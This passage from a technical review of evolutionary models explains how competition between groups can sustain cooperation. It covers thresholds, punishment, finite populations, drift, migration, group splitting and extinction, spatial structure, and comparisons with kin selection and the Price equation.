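This matches the threshold λ* if the most one-sided contest is between a group of all cooperators and a group of all defectors. In the game above, it is between groups with 75% cooperators and groups with none, so the theorem covers the Fermi rule only up to λ = 3.9, although λ* is 4.3. In a Stag Hunt, full cooperation takes over under the same conditions as in the basic model, as long as highly cooperative groups tend to beat less cooperative ones. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson reached a similar conclusion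 in 1990, but only for groups that reach an internal equilibrium between contests, a restriction the theorem removes.

Alexiou and Cooney conjecture, but do not prove, that λ* is the exact threshold, that a steady state exists above it, and that the population converges to it. They make a similar conjecture for Hawk–Dove games, where a group at the interior equilibrium replaces the all-defector group. Their evidence comes from calculating what a steady state would have to look like and from simulations with a uniform start. In the simulations, populations' success against an all-cooperator group closely followed the predicted formula for the Fermi rule, the Tullock contest and the fourth function in the table.

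For smooth victory functions, comparing growth rates supports the first conjecture. If cooperation died out with λ above λ*, opponents would eventually be nearly all defectors, so cooperative lineages would multiply faster than their numbers thinned out. Their share of the population would then grow past 1, which is impossible. Below λ*, these lineages multiply too slowly to offset the thinning, provided that all-cooperator groups beat no group more easily than they beat an all-defector group. Neither argument proves that the population settles into a steady state.

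### Does the shadow of lower-level selection remain?

The shadow of lower-level selection appears to remain when groups compete in pairs. As λ grows, a steady-state population's average chance of beating an all-cooperator group approaches one half but never exceeds it. In simulations using the Fermi rule, the Tullock contest and the fourth function in the table, populations gathered near 50% cooperators instead of the best mix of 75%. A group with 50% cooperators gets the same payoff as one with full cooperation. In a Hawk–Dove game where groups do best with 87.5% cooperators, the simulated population gathered near 75%.

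As in the basic model, every lineage spends all but a limited time close to full cooperation or full defection. If all-cooperator groups do at least as well as all-defector groups against every opponent, then a lineage near either extreme does no better than an all-cooperator group would against the same opponents. All-cooperator groups therefore cannot lose more than half their contests on average in the long run. If they did, every lineage would shrink exponentially, which is impossible because the shares of all lineages add up to 1.

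This limits the population's average success against all-cooperator groups. It doesn't show that the groups converge on one composition, since a mixture of stronger and weaker groups could have the same average. The evidence for convergence still comes from simulations.

### Punishing defectors

The first victory function in the table comes from a 2003 simulation of altruistic punishment by Boyd, Herbert Gintis, Samuel Bowles and Richerson, in which individuals give up some of their own payoff to punish defectors. They found that punishment and contests between groups could together sustain cooperation where neither could alone. Cooney (2024), in *Exploring the Evolution of Altruistic Punishment with a PDE Model*, turned their simulation into an equation.

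The model adds a third type to the donation game, the punisher, who cooperates and also punishes. Let x be the fraction of the group that cooperates, including punishers, and x_P the fraction that punishes. The payoffs are

- Plain cooperator: bx − c
- Defector: bx − px_P
- Punisher: bx − c − q − k(1 − x)

Here p is the loss that a punisher imposes on a defector, k is what the punisher pays for each defector it meets, and q is a fixed cost of being ready to punish. (In the previous section, q and k had other meanings.)

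A plain cooperator benefits from punishment without paying for it, so it always earns at least as much as a punisher. If the only cost is k, the cost of punishing a defector, the two earn the same once there are no defectors, and the group can then resist defectors if the share of punishers is at least c/p. If there is a fixed cost q, plain cooperators spread even in a group of punishers, and once they are common, defectors can spread too. A group made up only of punishers can resist defectors if p is greater than c + q, but within a single group only full defection is stable against both other types.

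Cooney first considers groups with only defectors and punishers, where x is the fraction of punishers. Then

π(x) = c + q + k − (p + k)x

G(x) = (b − c − q − k − p)x + (p + k)x²

In a group of punishers, a defector gains π(1) = c + q − p. If punishment is strong enough to make this negative, the game becomes a Stag Hunt and punishers take over for any λ above zero, provided that some groups start with enough of them. With weaker punishment, and with contests decided by the share of punishers, the results are

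λ* = θ(c + q − p)

average fraction of punishers = 1 − θ(c + q − p)/λ

For plain cooperators, the corresponding formulas have c in place of c + q − p. Punishment therefore helps cooperation if the punishment p is greater than the fixed cost q. These formulas agree with the main findings of the 2003 simulations, in which stronger punishment and more frequent contests increased cooperation, and a fixed cost made cooperation much harder to sustain. The formulas don't include the cost k because punishers incur it only when they meet defectors, and a group near full cooperation has hardly any.

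### When stronger punishment makes groups poorer

The results are less simple when contests depend on payoffs. Punishment hurts both sides, so a group with some punishers and many defectors can earn less than a group with only defectors. Suppose that the payoff difference relative to the full range decides each contest, as in the second function above. Since an all-defector group earns 0, the threshold becomes

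λ* = θ(c + q − p)(G_max − G_min)/(b − c − q)

Stronger punishment lowers the middle factor, but it can also widen the range from G_min to G_max. The next table shows the effect for b = 2, c = 1, q = 0.9, k = 0, θ = 1 and λ = 5. An all-punisher group always earns 0.1.

| Punishment p | Defector's gain among punishers | Worst possible group payoff | Threshold λ* | Average payoff in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
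| 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 1.9 | 0.062 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0 | 1.8 | 0.064 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | −0.08 | 2.5 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.9 | −0.20 | 2.7 | 0.046 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | −0.33 | 1.7 | 0.066 |
| 2 | −0.1 | −0.45 | 0 | 0.100 |

As p increases, the average payoff rises slightly, falls and then rises again, while the threshold moves in the opposite direction. Up to p = 0.1, no group earns less than an all-defector group, and punishment only reduces the gain from defecting. Above that, the worst possible group becomes poorer. At p = 1, it has 45% punishers and earns −0.2, and the full range of payoffs is three times as wide as at p = 0.1. An all-punisher group still earns 0.1 more than an all-defector group, but its chance of winning against one falls from 100% to 67%. As p approaches c + q, the gain from defecting almost disappears, which outweighs the wider range.

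Cooney found the same pattern in simulations of the Tullock contest when the fixed cost was high, but not for the Fermi rule or the fourth function. The pattern doesn't occur in the basic model either. The two functions that produce it both use G_min, the payoff of the worst possible composition. G_min changes the odds of every contest, even if no group in the population has that composition. The finding therefore depends heavily on whether a group's strength in a real contest is measured against such a baseline.

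A higher cost k can also increase the number of punishers while lowering the average payoff. With the second victory function and θ = 2, the steady state had more punishers at k = 4 than at k = 0.1, but punishing reduced payoffs by more than the extra cooperation raised them. Simulations with the Fermi rule gave the same result. A larger share of cooperators therefore does not always mean that groups are better off.

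### Defectors, cooperators and punishers together

The evidence for groups with all three types comes from simulations that start with every mixture equally common. Cooney ran them only for the first two victory functions, because the others would require the odds of victory for every pair of three-type groups.

With contests decided by the share of individuals who cooperate, b = 3, c = 1, p = 0.5, k = 0.1, no fixed cost and λ = 4, most groups ended up mostly punishers. Plain cooperators gained too little from leaving punishment to others to prevent this. In a group with 10% defectors, they earn only 0.01 more than punishers. Overall cooperation was close to the level predicted for groups of defectors and punishers, and clearly higher than without punishers. At λ = 4 and θ = 1, the formulas give 87.5% with punishers and 75% without.

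With contests decided by payoffs and a fixed cost of 0.1 instead of k, the outcome depended on λ. Punishers were most common at λ = 3 and plain cooperators at λ = 10. The average payoff was close to whichever was higher, the prediction for groups of defectors and punishers or the one for groups of defectors and plain cooperators:

Defectors and punishers: 1.9 − 1.14/λ

Defectors and plain cooperators: 2 − 2/λ

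The two are equal at λ ≈ 8.6. Below this value, punishment is worth its fixed cost because it slows the spread of defectors. Above it, contests between groups keep defectors rare enough that punishment is no longer worth the fixed cost. The simulations no longer matched the formulas at a fixed cost of 0.4, so comparing the types two at a time is unreliable when the fixed cost is high.

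## Do the results hold for small groups, and for groups that split, die out or live in space?

The equation in the earlier sections describes infinitely many groups, each infinitely large, that copy themselves exactly and never exchange members. Without these assumptions, the outcome usually still depends on how the group payoff gap, G(1) − G(0), compares with the defector's advantage, π(x), but it usually no longer depends on θ, which measures how thinly the initial groups are spread near full cooperation.

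### Taking over a finite population

In a finite population without mutation, one type eventually takes over, so the question is which type is more likely to. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak studied this in 2006 with a model in which only individuals reproduce. The population has M groups of at most N members. An individual reproduces with probability proportional to its fitness, and its offspring joins the same group. If the group then has more than N members, a random member usually dies. With a small probability, the group instead splits, its members dividing at random between two new groups, and a randomly chosen group dies out to keep the number of groups at M. Members of cooperative groups reproduce faster, so these groups split more often.

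Traulsen and Nowak assume that groups split so rarely that each contains only one type by the time it does. A lone cooperator among defectors must then take over its own group, after which that group must take over the population. The probability that both happen is the cooperator's fixation probability, ρ_C, and ρ_D is the same probability for a lone defector among cooperators. Selection favours cooperation, in their terms, if ρ_C is larger than ρ_D. For the donation game under weak selection, this requires

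b/c > 1 + N/(M − 2)

The rule comes from counting steps. Suppose that a payoff of p multiplies an individual's or a group's rate of reproduction by e^(wp), where w is the intensity of selection. The ratio ρ_C/ρ_D is then a product with one factor for each step on the way to a takeover, and each factor is the cooperators' rate divided by the defectors' rate. Taking over a group requires N − 1 steps. At each one, a defector is ahead by c + b/(N − 1), because a cooperator can't receive its own help. Taking over the population requires M − 1 steps, and at each one a cooperative group is ahead by b − c. Together these give

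ln(ρ_C/ρ_D) = w[(M − 1)(b − c) − (N − 1)c − b]

The right side is positive exactly when the rule holds. Extra groups add steps at which cooperators have the advantage, and extra members add steps at which defectors do.

Selection can favour cooperation in this sense even when a lone cooperator has almost no chance. The table shows this for b = 3, c = 1 and w = 0.1.

| | 10 groups of 10 | 1,000 groups of 100 |
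|---|---|---|
| b/c needed | 2.25 | 1.10 |
| Chance that a lone cooperator takes over | 1.07% | 0.00007% |
| Chance that a lone defector takes over | 0.59% | below 10^(−80) |
| Chance for either without selection | 1% | 0.001% |

In the larger population, b/c is far above the required ratio, but a lone cooperator is 15 times less likely to take over than it would be without selection, because cooperation almost never spreads beyond its own group. The rule holds only because a lone defector is much less likely to take over than a lone cooperator.

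### How the finite threshold compares with λ*

Cooney and colleagues adapted this model so that payoffs can affect individuals and groups with different intensities, w_I and w_G. To simplify the payoffs, they also let individuals play against themselves. Cooperation is then favoured when

w_G/w_I > [(N − 1)/(M − 1)] × ½[π(0) + π(1)]/[G(1) − G(0)]

(They print M − 2 instead of M − 1, but the product they evaluate has M − 1 factors.) For the donation game, this becomes

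b/c > 1 + (w_I/w_G)(N − 1)/(M − 1)

The corresponding rule for the equation is b/c > 1 + θ/λ, with λ = Λw_G/w_I. Both thresholds divide an individual incentive by the same group incentive, and neither depends on the payoffs of mixed groups. Both grow without limit as the payoff of an all-cooperator group falls to that of an all-defector group.

The finite threshold and λ* differ in three ways. First, the finite threshold includes π(0), because a lone cooperator has to survive among defectors, whereas in the equation the outcome depends only on lineages that start near full cooperation. In the synergy game with b = 3, c = 1 and d = −1.5, π(0) is 1 and π(1) is 2.5, so the finite threshold is 3.5 times (N − 1)/(M − 1), while λ* is 5θ. Second, the finite threshold has (N − 1)/(M − 1) where λ* has θ, because the population always starts from a single mutant. Third, the finite threshold doesn't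 depend on Λ, the rate at which groups copy themselves. Group events are so rare that selection inside each group always finishes before the next one, so making them rarer changes nothing. In the equation, rarer group events lower λ and hurt cooperation.

The two results therefore describe opposite extremes. The finite model can't show whether cooperators and defectors coexist inside groups, because it assumes that mixed groups have disappeared before groups compete.

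### Drift and migration

Motoo Kimura's model of 1983 has infinitely many groups of finite size, so genetic drift remains, and individuals can move between groups. Fontanari and Serva (2013), in *Nonlinear group survival in Kimura's model for the evolution of altruism*, write it for organisms with one copy of each gene. Defectors have a constant advantage s, and an all-cooperator group grows faster than an all-defector group by g. In each generation, migrants drawn from the whole population replace a fraction μ of every group. With x̄ for the average fraction of cooperators, the equation is

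∂u/∂t = (1/2N) ∂²/∂x²[x(1 − x)u] + ∂/∂x{[sx(1 − x) + μ(x − x̄)]u} + g(x − x̄)u

The first term is drift. The second combines selection inside groups, which lowers x, with migration, which pulls every group towards the average. The last is competition between groups. Kimura's original version also includes mutation, and *Multilevel mutation-selection systems and set-valued duals* (Dawson, 2018) sets out that version in full.

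Shimakura (1985), in *Existence and uniqueness of solutions for a diffusion model of intergroup selection*, proved that Kimura's equation has a solution and that, under a stronger assumption, the solution is unique. Ogura and Shimakura (1987), in *Asymptotic Properties for Kimura's Diffusion Model with Altruistic Allele*, then listed the equation's stationary distributions for organisms with two copies of each gene.

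Fontanari and Serva found a short argument that settles the long-run outcome. They follow the population average of e^(gx/μ), which gives extra weight to cooperative groups. With this choice of weight, the migration and group-competition terms cancel, and the average changes at the rate

(g/μ)[g/(2Nμ) − s] × (average of e^(gx/μ)x(1 − x))

The last factor is positive as long as any group is mixed, and migration keeps producing mixed groups as long as both types exist. The sign therefore depends only on the square bracket. If g > 2Nμs, the weighted average rises until every group contains only cooperators, and if g < 2Nμs, it falls until every group contains only defectors.

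This holds for every starting population that contains both types, so θ has no effect on the outcome. The start matters only when g equals 2Nμs exactly. The population then settles at the Beta density

x^(2Nμx̄ − 1) (1 − x)^(2Nμ(1 − x̄) − 1)

up to a constant, and the starting population determines x̄. Even here, migration and drift set the exponent near full cooperation, which is 2Nμ(1 − x̄).

To compare this with λ*, take the birth–death process of the earlier sections, in which drift is twice as fast and the condition becomes g > Nμs. With donation-game payoffs, s = w_I c and g = Λw_G(b − c), so cooperators take over if

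b/c > 1 + Nμ/λ

The number of migrants each group receives per generation, Nμ, replaces θ. At λ = 1, the benefit must exceed 1.1 times the cost if a group receives one migrant every ten generations, 2 times if it receives one per generation, and 11 times if it receives ten per generation.

Migration has the same effect in Traulsen and Nowak's model, where some offspring move to another group. If v individuals migrate for every group that splits, and N and M are large, the rule becomes

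b/c > 1 + N/M + v

When there are many more groups than members per group, N/M is negligible. Payoffs there affect individuals and groups equally, so λ = Λ and v = Nμ/Λ. The two models then give the same condition, although one follows lone mutants and the other follows a whole distribution of groups.

This condition is hard to meet if groups rarely compete. With w_G = w_I and one group event per hundred generations, a single migrant per generation raises the required ratio to 101. The biologist Egbert Leigh, whom Dawson quotes, called Kimura's conditions "so wonderfully improbable" that most biologists concentrated on selection among individuals. But Leigh added that group selection strong enough to overcome selection within groups was crucial in some major evolutionary transitions.

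### Why the starting tail stops mattering

In Kimura's model without migration, cooperators take over for any g above zero, however large the defectors' advantage. Drift turns some groups into all cooperators, and these groups then multiply with no losses, as if θ had been zero from the start.

How often drift removes all the defectors from a group depends on the group's size. If defectors have a 1% advantage, a group of 100 that starts with equal numbers of both types has a 27% chance of ending with only cooperators. For a group of 10,000, the chance is about 4 × 10^(−44), so no real population would contain such a group. But a group of 10,000 with only 10 defectors loses all of them by chance 82% of the time, and one with 50 defectors does so 37% of the time. Drift therefore matters mainly for groups whose fraction of defectors is below about 1/(2Ns), which is 0.005 here. If the groups'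 initial fractions of cooperators are uniformly distributed, one group in 200 lies in that range, far more than the share of groups that decide the outcome in the equation without drift.

Without drift, cooperation is lost instead. If N is infinite, the square bracket in Fontanari and Serva's argument is just −s, so any steady migration ends cooperation in the donation game, for any λ and any starting population that contains defectors. Migration brings defectors into even the most cooperative groups, and nothing removes them again. The basic equation, which includes neither drift nor migration, lies between a case where cooperators always win and one where they always lose. Its threshold is a good guide only over times too short for migration to matter, and in groups too large for drift to create new all-cooperator groups.

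*Two level natural selection with a quasi-stationarity approach* supports this for groups that drift but don't exchange members. Cooperators can come to dominate even if no group starts with a cooperator majority. If drift is weak, there is again a sharp threshold like Luo and Mattingly's, and cooperators win in practice only if a noticeable share of groups start with a large majority of cooperators.

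The paper also examines how long mixtures last when the number of groups is finite, so that one type must eventually take over. While both types survive, the population settles into the same random pattern from any mixed start, and it leaves that pattern at a constant average rate. The rate depends on M and N, but the proof does not include a formula for it.

Mutation has much the same effect as migration. *A scaling law of multilevel evolution* (2020) restates Kimura's condition for an exact balance between the two levels of selection, which contains the sum of the migration rate and the mutation rates in both directions. Kimura assumed that selection barely changes the frequency of cooperators, so the condition is an approximation for weak selection. It implies that, without migration, the group size at which the two levels balance is inversely proportional to the mutation rate. In the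 2020 paper's own model, where the trait varies continuously, this group size hardly depends on the mutation rate when selection is weak, so the relation depends on how traits vary.

### When cooperators and defectors coexist

In the basic equation, the donation game leads to lasting mixtures for every λ above the threshold. In Kimura's model, the same linear payoffs lead to a mixture only on the boundary g = 2Nμs. Fontanari and Serva add a quadratic term to the group's growth rate to obtain lasting mixtures elsewhere. The growth rate becomes gx + hx(1 − x), with |h| ≤ |g|.

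If h is positive, the first few cooperators help the group most, and the boundary widens into a band where both types persist whatever the starting population. For example, when 2Ng and 2Nμ are both 1 and 2Nh is 0.5, cooperators take over if 2Ns is below about 0.82, defectors take over if it is above about 1.15, and the two coexist in between. Without the curved term, the switch from cooperators to defectors happens at 2Ns = 1. If h is negative, the two types never coexist, and for a range of parameters the starting population determines which one takes over.

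They also tried a group advantage that exists only if at least half the members cooperate. Cooperators and defectors again coexist over a range of conditions. This can happen even if every group starts with fewer than half its members cooperating, because drift will push some groups above that threshold.

Schonmann, Vicente and Boyd (2019), in *Invasion, polymorphic equilibria and fixation of a mutant social allele*, reach a similar result for many groups of any fixed size under weak selection. Each new group descends from an old one with probability proportional to the old group's average fitness, and a fraction of individuals then migrate. With linear benefits, one type always takes over. With some non-linear benefits, such as when cooperators continue only if enough others do, rare cooperators take over if migration is low, coexist with defectors if it is intermediate, and can't spread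 if it is high.

They also show that these conditions need not depend on how often groups compete. If cooperators pay a cost only when groups are in conflict, making conflicts rarer reduces both the costs and the benefits of cooperating. Λ matters in the basic model because defectors gain all the time, while cooperative groups gain only when groups reproduce.

### Groups that split

In *A large-population limit for a Markovian model of group-structured populations*, Puhalskii and Simon (2019) let groups split, dividing their members among the new groups, instead of copying themselves exactly. Individuals are born, die and migrate, and groups split and go extinct, at rates that can depend on the group's composition. The size and number of groups can vary, and there can be more than two types of individual. They prove that the random process approaches a single deterministic equation as the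 number and size of groups grow, much as Luo and Mattingly did for groups that copy themselves. They don't derive a threshold for cooperation from the equation.

Splitting matters because it creates new differences between groups, which exact copying never does. Suppose each member of a group of N joins one of two daughter groups at random, with equal probability. If the parent's fraction of cooperators is x, each daughter's fraction differs from x at random, with a variance of about x(1 − x)/N. When a group of 100 with 50 cooperators splits, one daughter typically has about 55% cooperators and the other about 45%.

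Splitting has the strongest effect near full cooperation. A group with one defector always produces a daughter group with no defectors. A group with 5 defectors does so 6% of the time, and a group with 10 does so 0.2% of the time. Splitting, like drift, can therefore turn groups close to full cooperation into all-cooperator groups. If members are assigned to daughter groups independently, the effect disappears in very large groups, where splitting is the same as copying. The effect remains if similar individuals tend to leave together.

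In *Fission as a source of variation for group selection* (2024), Burton Simon, Yaroslav Ispolatov and Michael Doebeli scale the random differences by a factor r, where r = 1 corresponds to the coin toss. They find that the variance between daughter groups grows in proportion to r² when r is small. In their models, a larger r leads to more cooperation, and stronger selection within groups leads to less.

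Simon, Jeffrey Fletcher and Doebeli (2013) and Simon and Mark Pilosov (2016) simulated Simon's model with splitting and extinction. According to Puhalskii and Simon, these simulations showed that models which leave out or misrepresent the birth and death of groups vastly underestimate the strength of group selection, though Simon is describing results from a model he helped develop. The results don't mean that exact copying always underestimates cooperation, since a group that copies itself keeps its high share of cooperators, while one that splits can pass most of its defectors to one daughter.

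### Groups that die out

In Traulsen and Nowak's model, groups differ in how often they split, but every group is equally likely to die out. In *Promotion of Cooperation by Selective Group Extinction*, Böttcher and Nagler (2016) make a group's probability of extinction inversely proportional to the average fitness of its members. They have in mind threats to a whole group, such as war and famine.

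A cooperative group is now ahead twice at each step between groups, since it is more likely to split and less likely to die out. The term (M − 1)(b − c) in the earlier calculation doubles, and the rule without migration becomes

b/c > 1 + N/(2M − 3)

When N and M are large and v individuals migrate per split, it becomes

b/c > 1 + (N/M + v)/2

The next table compares the required ratios, using the exact formulas for finite N and M. In the last two columns, one individual migrates for every group that splits.

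| Group size | Number of groups | Random extinction | Selective extinction | Random extinction, with migration | Selective extinction, with migration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.25 | 1.59 | 3.53 | 2.18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.10 | 1.05 | 2.12 | 1.56 |
| 100 | 10 | 13.5 | 6.9 | 14.8 | 7.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 2.02 | 1.51 | 3.04 | 2.02 |

Selective extinction roughly halves the amount by which the benefit must exceed the cost. Böttcher and Nagler checked their formula by simulating evenly mixed populations and finding the ratio at which each type took over equally often. With a splitting probability of 0.001 and w = 0.1, the results matched the formula closely. They assume that each group contains only one type by the time it splits, so the payoffs of mixed groups don't matter. They expect these payoffs to matter if groups split more often.

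In another model of group death, described in *The key role of cheaters in the persistence of cooperation*, groups with more cooperators are more likely to survive, while defectors reproduce faster inside them. Counterintuitively, the presence of defectors can help cooperators persist in the long run and is sometimes essential for it. Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli list A. Fog's *Simulation of group selection models* (2026) among the models in which competition between groups depends on an overall property of the group, such as its size or its level of cooperation.

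### Groups with neighbours

In the basic model, any group can replace any other. Two ways of adding space have opposite effects on cooperation.

In *The cancellation effect at the group level*, Aslıhan Akdeniz and Matthijs van Veelen placed groups on a circle and let them compete only with nearby groups. More cooperative groups did better, as in the basic model, but local competition lowered the chance that a lone cooperator takes over, relative to the chance that a lone defector does. A cooperative group's descendants settle next to it, so cooperative groups lose much of their advantage by replacing each other.

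In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (Ispolatov, Simon and Doebeli, June 2026), groups also play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. A group's payoff is b times the average cooperation of its two neighbours minus c times its own cooperation. Cooperation is therefore costly both to the individual within the group and to the group among its neighbours. If groups met at random, selection at both levels would work against cooperation.

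The simulations had 1,000 groups of about 100 individuals on a ring, with b = 2.5 and c = 1. Each individual had a level of cooperation between 0 and 1, which small mutations could change. Groups split at random, and r measured how random the splitting was. Each group was updated about once per unit of time. In that time, an individual had about 1,000 offspring on average, most of which died because crowding limited the group's size. The strength of selection within groups per birth ranged from 0.0001 to 0.001 in most runs. The simulations lasted up to 50,000 units of time.

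They compared two rules for replacing groups:

- **Split first.** A group splits, and one of its daughters replaces a neighbour.
- **Death first.** A group dies out, and a daughter of one of its neighbours takes its place.

In each case, the group that splits or dies first is chosen globally, by comparing payoffs across the whole ring, and the neighbour is then chosen locally. Selection could act on either choice or both.

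Cooperation died out whenever the choice of neighbour was random, even without selection inside groups. When payoffs determined which neighbour died or reproduced, cooperation could persist, even if the global choice was completely random. Under the split-first rule, cooperation persisted at a selection strength of 0.0001 for r = 1 and r = 2, and 0.0005 for r = 5. Cooperation was higher with more random splitting. The death-first rule gave similar results but somewhat less cooperation.

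A simplified case shows why the choice of neighbour matters. Suppose that every group contains either only cooperators or only defectors, and that a long stretch of cooperative groups borders a long stretch of defector groups. With b = 2.5 and c = 1, the payoffs are:

| Position of the group | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Cooperative, away from the border | 1.5 |
| Cooperative, at the border | 0.25 |
| Defector, at the border | 1.25 |
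| Defector, away from the border | 0 |

If the cooperative group at the border splits, its neighbours earn 1.5 and 1.25, so it replaces the lower-earning one, the defector group, and cooperation advances. If the defector group at the border splits, its neighbours earn 0.25 and 0, so it replaces the one earning 0, another defector group, and nothing changes. Cooperation can therefore only advance, as long as b is more than 2c. If the replaced neighbour is chosen at random instead, each border group is equally likely to replace the other when it splits. The defector group earns more and so splits more often, and cooperation retreats.

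The same payoffs explain why strong global selection can slow the advance of cooperation, since it gives the defector group more chances to split than the cooperator group it borders. In the simulations without selection inside groups, cooperation under the split-first rule was highest when the first group was chosen at random. When selection inside groups was strong relative to the randomness of splitting, cooperation was highest under moderate global selection, which favoured splitting by groups inside cooperative clusters. Under the death-first rule, cooperation was always highest when the global choice was random.

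The pattern also held in two dimensions. On a 50 by 50 grid with b = 4.5, r = 5 and four neighbours per group, average cooperation settled at 0.59 when within-group selection strength was 0.002, and at 0.51 when it was 0.004. These are single examples, and the study doesn't derive a formula for the threshold.

All groups began with the same random mix of individuals, and the average level of cooperation was about one half. In the basic equation, cooperation dies out from such a start for every λ, because no group is close to full cooperation. Here, random splitting kept creating more cooperative groups, and local selection kept them together.

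This kind of clustering can matter even when no groups exist at the start. *Multiscale selection in spatially structured populations* describes a model in which individuals live on a plane, move slowly, help those nearby and compete with them for resources. They spontaneously form colonies, which help altruism evolve.

### Which conclusions carry over

The next table compares the conditions for cooperation in the donation game. Under the finite-population conditions, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a lone defector. The other conditions describe the fate of a whole population.

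| Model | Condition on b/c | Effect of the start near full cooperation | Lasting mixtures in the donation game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic equation | above 1 + θ/λ | Decisive | Yes |
| Finite population, groups rarely split | above 1 + N/(M − 2) | None, since it starts from one mutant | No |
| The same with selective extinction | above 1 + N/(2M − 3) | None, for the same reason | No |
| Drift and migration, many groups | above 1 + Nμ/λ | None, except exactly at the threshold | Only at the threshold |
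| Splitting with random differences | No formula | Not needed for cooperation to persist | In simulations with mutation |
| Neighbouring groups that play a prisoner's dilemma | No formula | Not needed for cooperation to persist | In simulations with mutation |

As in the basic model, strong enough competition between groups can sustain a trait that loses inside every group. This holds in all of these models except when migration has no drift to oppose it. The formulas also keep the basic model's ratio of individual to group incentives. The exact value of λ* and the Beta distribution of groups that θ selects don't carry over.

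The shadow of lower-level selection is largely untested. Fontanari and Serva's curved payoffs never make a mixed group better than an all-cooperator group, and the finite-population models rule out mixed groups, so neither can show whether the long-run average payoff stays below the all-cooperator payoff, G(1). The spatial simulations can't show this either, because a group's payoff there depends on its neighbours. The protocell results already show that the average can exceed G(1) where drift is strong. A useful test would be a game in which mixed groups earn most, such as the synergy game with b = 4, c = 1 and d = −2, played in groups of about 100 that split at random. The basic equation predicts 50% cooperators in this game when λ is very large.

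## Can kin selection explain the same results, and what has been observed?

In simple models, kin selection gives exactly the same conditions for cooperation as competition between groups, but it does not by itself give the long-run outcome of the two-level selection equation. Experiments and field studies show that a trait can become less common within every group and still become more common overall, but they haven't tested the thresholds.

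### Hamilton's rule

Biologists who favour kin selection argue that competition between groups helps cooperators only because members of a group resemble each other. If every group had the same share of cooperators, all groups would earn the same and competition between them would change nothing. Cooperators gain when their help goes mostly to other cooperators, and this usually happens because groupmates share recent ancestors. On this view, the rule that W. D. Hamilton published in 1964 already covers group selection. A gene for helping spreads if

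rb > c

where r is the relatedness between the helper and those it helps. In a population of large groups, r is the chance that a cooperator's groupmate is a cooperator, minus the chance that a defector's groupmate is one. The assortment parameter r in an earlier section is the same difference inside a single group, which is why cooperators won there when br > c.

In a donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, there are two equally common groups with cooperator fractions of 0.8 and 0.2. A cooperator's groupmate is a cooperator 68% of the time, while a defector's groupmate is a cooperator 32% of the time. So r = 0.68 − 0.32 = 0.36 and rb = 1.08, which is just above c, and cooperators do better overall.

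### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970, and extended it in 1972, that splits the change in the average of any trait into a part between groups and a part within groups. For the fraction of cooperators, when payoffs affect individuals and groups equally (λ = 1), it becomes

rate of change = (covariance across groups of G(x) and x) − (average of x(1 − x)π(x))

In the donation game, this is the formula from an earlier section, (b − c) × variance − c × (average of x(1 − x)). The next table shows the formula's two parts for the pairs of groups used in that section.

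| | Groups at 0.8 and 0.2 | Groups at 0.7 and 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of x across groups | 0.09 | 0.04 |
| Average of x(1 − x) | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| Between-group part | +0.18 | +0.08 |
| Within-group part | −0.16 | −0.21 |
| Rate of change of cooperation | +0.02 | −0.13 |
| Relatedness r | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| rb − c | +0.08 | −0.52 |

The last row always has the same sign as the rate of change. The variance across groups and the average of x(1 − x) add up to x̄(1 − x̄), where x̄ is the average fraction of cooperators, and r is the share of this total that lies between groups. Substituting r into the two parts gives

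rate of change = x̄(1 − x̄)(rb − c)

For any other λ, cooperation rises when r[λ(b − c) + c] > c, which is Hamilton's rule with a benefit that includes the effect of competition between groups.

Andy Gardner argues in *Price's equation made clear* (2020) that kin selection and group selection are two ways of describing one process, and that the long debate was "largely over nothing". But in *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (2015), he points out that kin selection can act without group selection, even in a population divided into clear family groups, so he does not treat it as a special kind of group selection.

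### The reply to Traulsen and Nowak

Traulsen and Nowak presented their 2006 model of groups that split as a mechanism distinct from kin selection, and challenged others to derive its results by kin-selection methods. Lehmann, Keller and colleagues (2007), in *Group selection and kin selection*, did so without changing any of the model's assumptions. They followed a cooperative mutant through two stages:

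1. While the mutant spreads within its own group, only its effect on its own reproduction counts, and that effect is negative.
2. Once its group competes with others, every group contains a single type, so relatedness within groups is 1, and the benefit that members give each other counts in full.

Adding the two effects, each weighted according to the life cycle, gives the same condition on b/c that Traulsen and Nowak found, for any number and size of groups.

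Lehmann and colleagues then changed the life cycle so that relatedness could fall below 1. All adults reproduce at once and die, groups compete in every generation, and a fraction μ of individuals then migrates. With M groups of N members, relatedness and the condition for cooperation are approximately

R = 1 − (N − 1)(1/M + 2μ)

b/c > 1 + N/M + 2Nμ

With 100 groups of 10 and 1% migration, relatedness is 0.73 and the benefit must exceed 1.3 times the cost for selection to favor cooperation. This condition has the same form as Traulsen and Nowak's, with 2Nμ in place of the number of migrants per split.

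They also explain why competition among relatives does not cancel the benefit of helping. In both models, a successful group replaces a random group from the whole population rather than its neighboring relatives. This is not true of Akdeniz and van Veelen's model, where groups are arranged on a circle. *The cancellation effect at the group level* derives their result for weak selection using inclusive fitness, the accounting method behind Hamilton's rule. Van Veelen is one of the main critics of the claim that inclusive fitness always works, so the dispute is about how widely the method applies.

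### Where the kin-selection method runs out

Van Veelen, Luo and Simon (2014), in *A simple model of group selection that cannot be analyzed with inclusive fitness*, argue that inclusive fitness cannot be used to analyze a model of Luo's kind, partly because relatedness would need a different definition for every value of the model's parameters.

The donation game shows how this can arise. Suppose that we want a rule of the form Rb > c, where b and c are simply the payoffs of the game. To predict correctly whether cooperation rises, R has to equal

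λ × variance / [λ × variance + average of x(1 − x)]

For groups with cooperator frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, R is 0.22 at λ = 0.5, 0.36 at λ = 1 and 0.53 at λ = 2. The groups are the same in all three cases, so R no longer measures how alike their members are.

A defender of Hamilton's rule can reply that λ should be counted as part of the benefit. If the benefit is defined as λ(b − c) + c, relatedness stays at 0.36 throughout. This works because each extra cooperator in the donation game adds the same amount to the group payoff.

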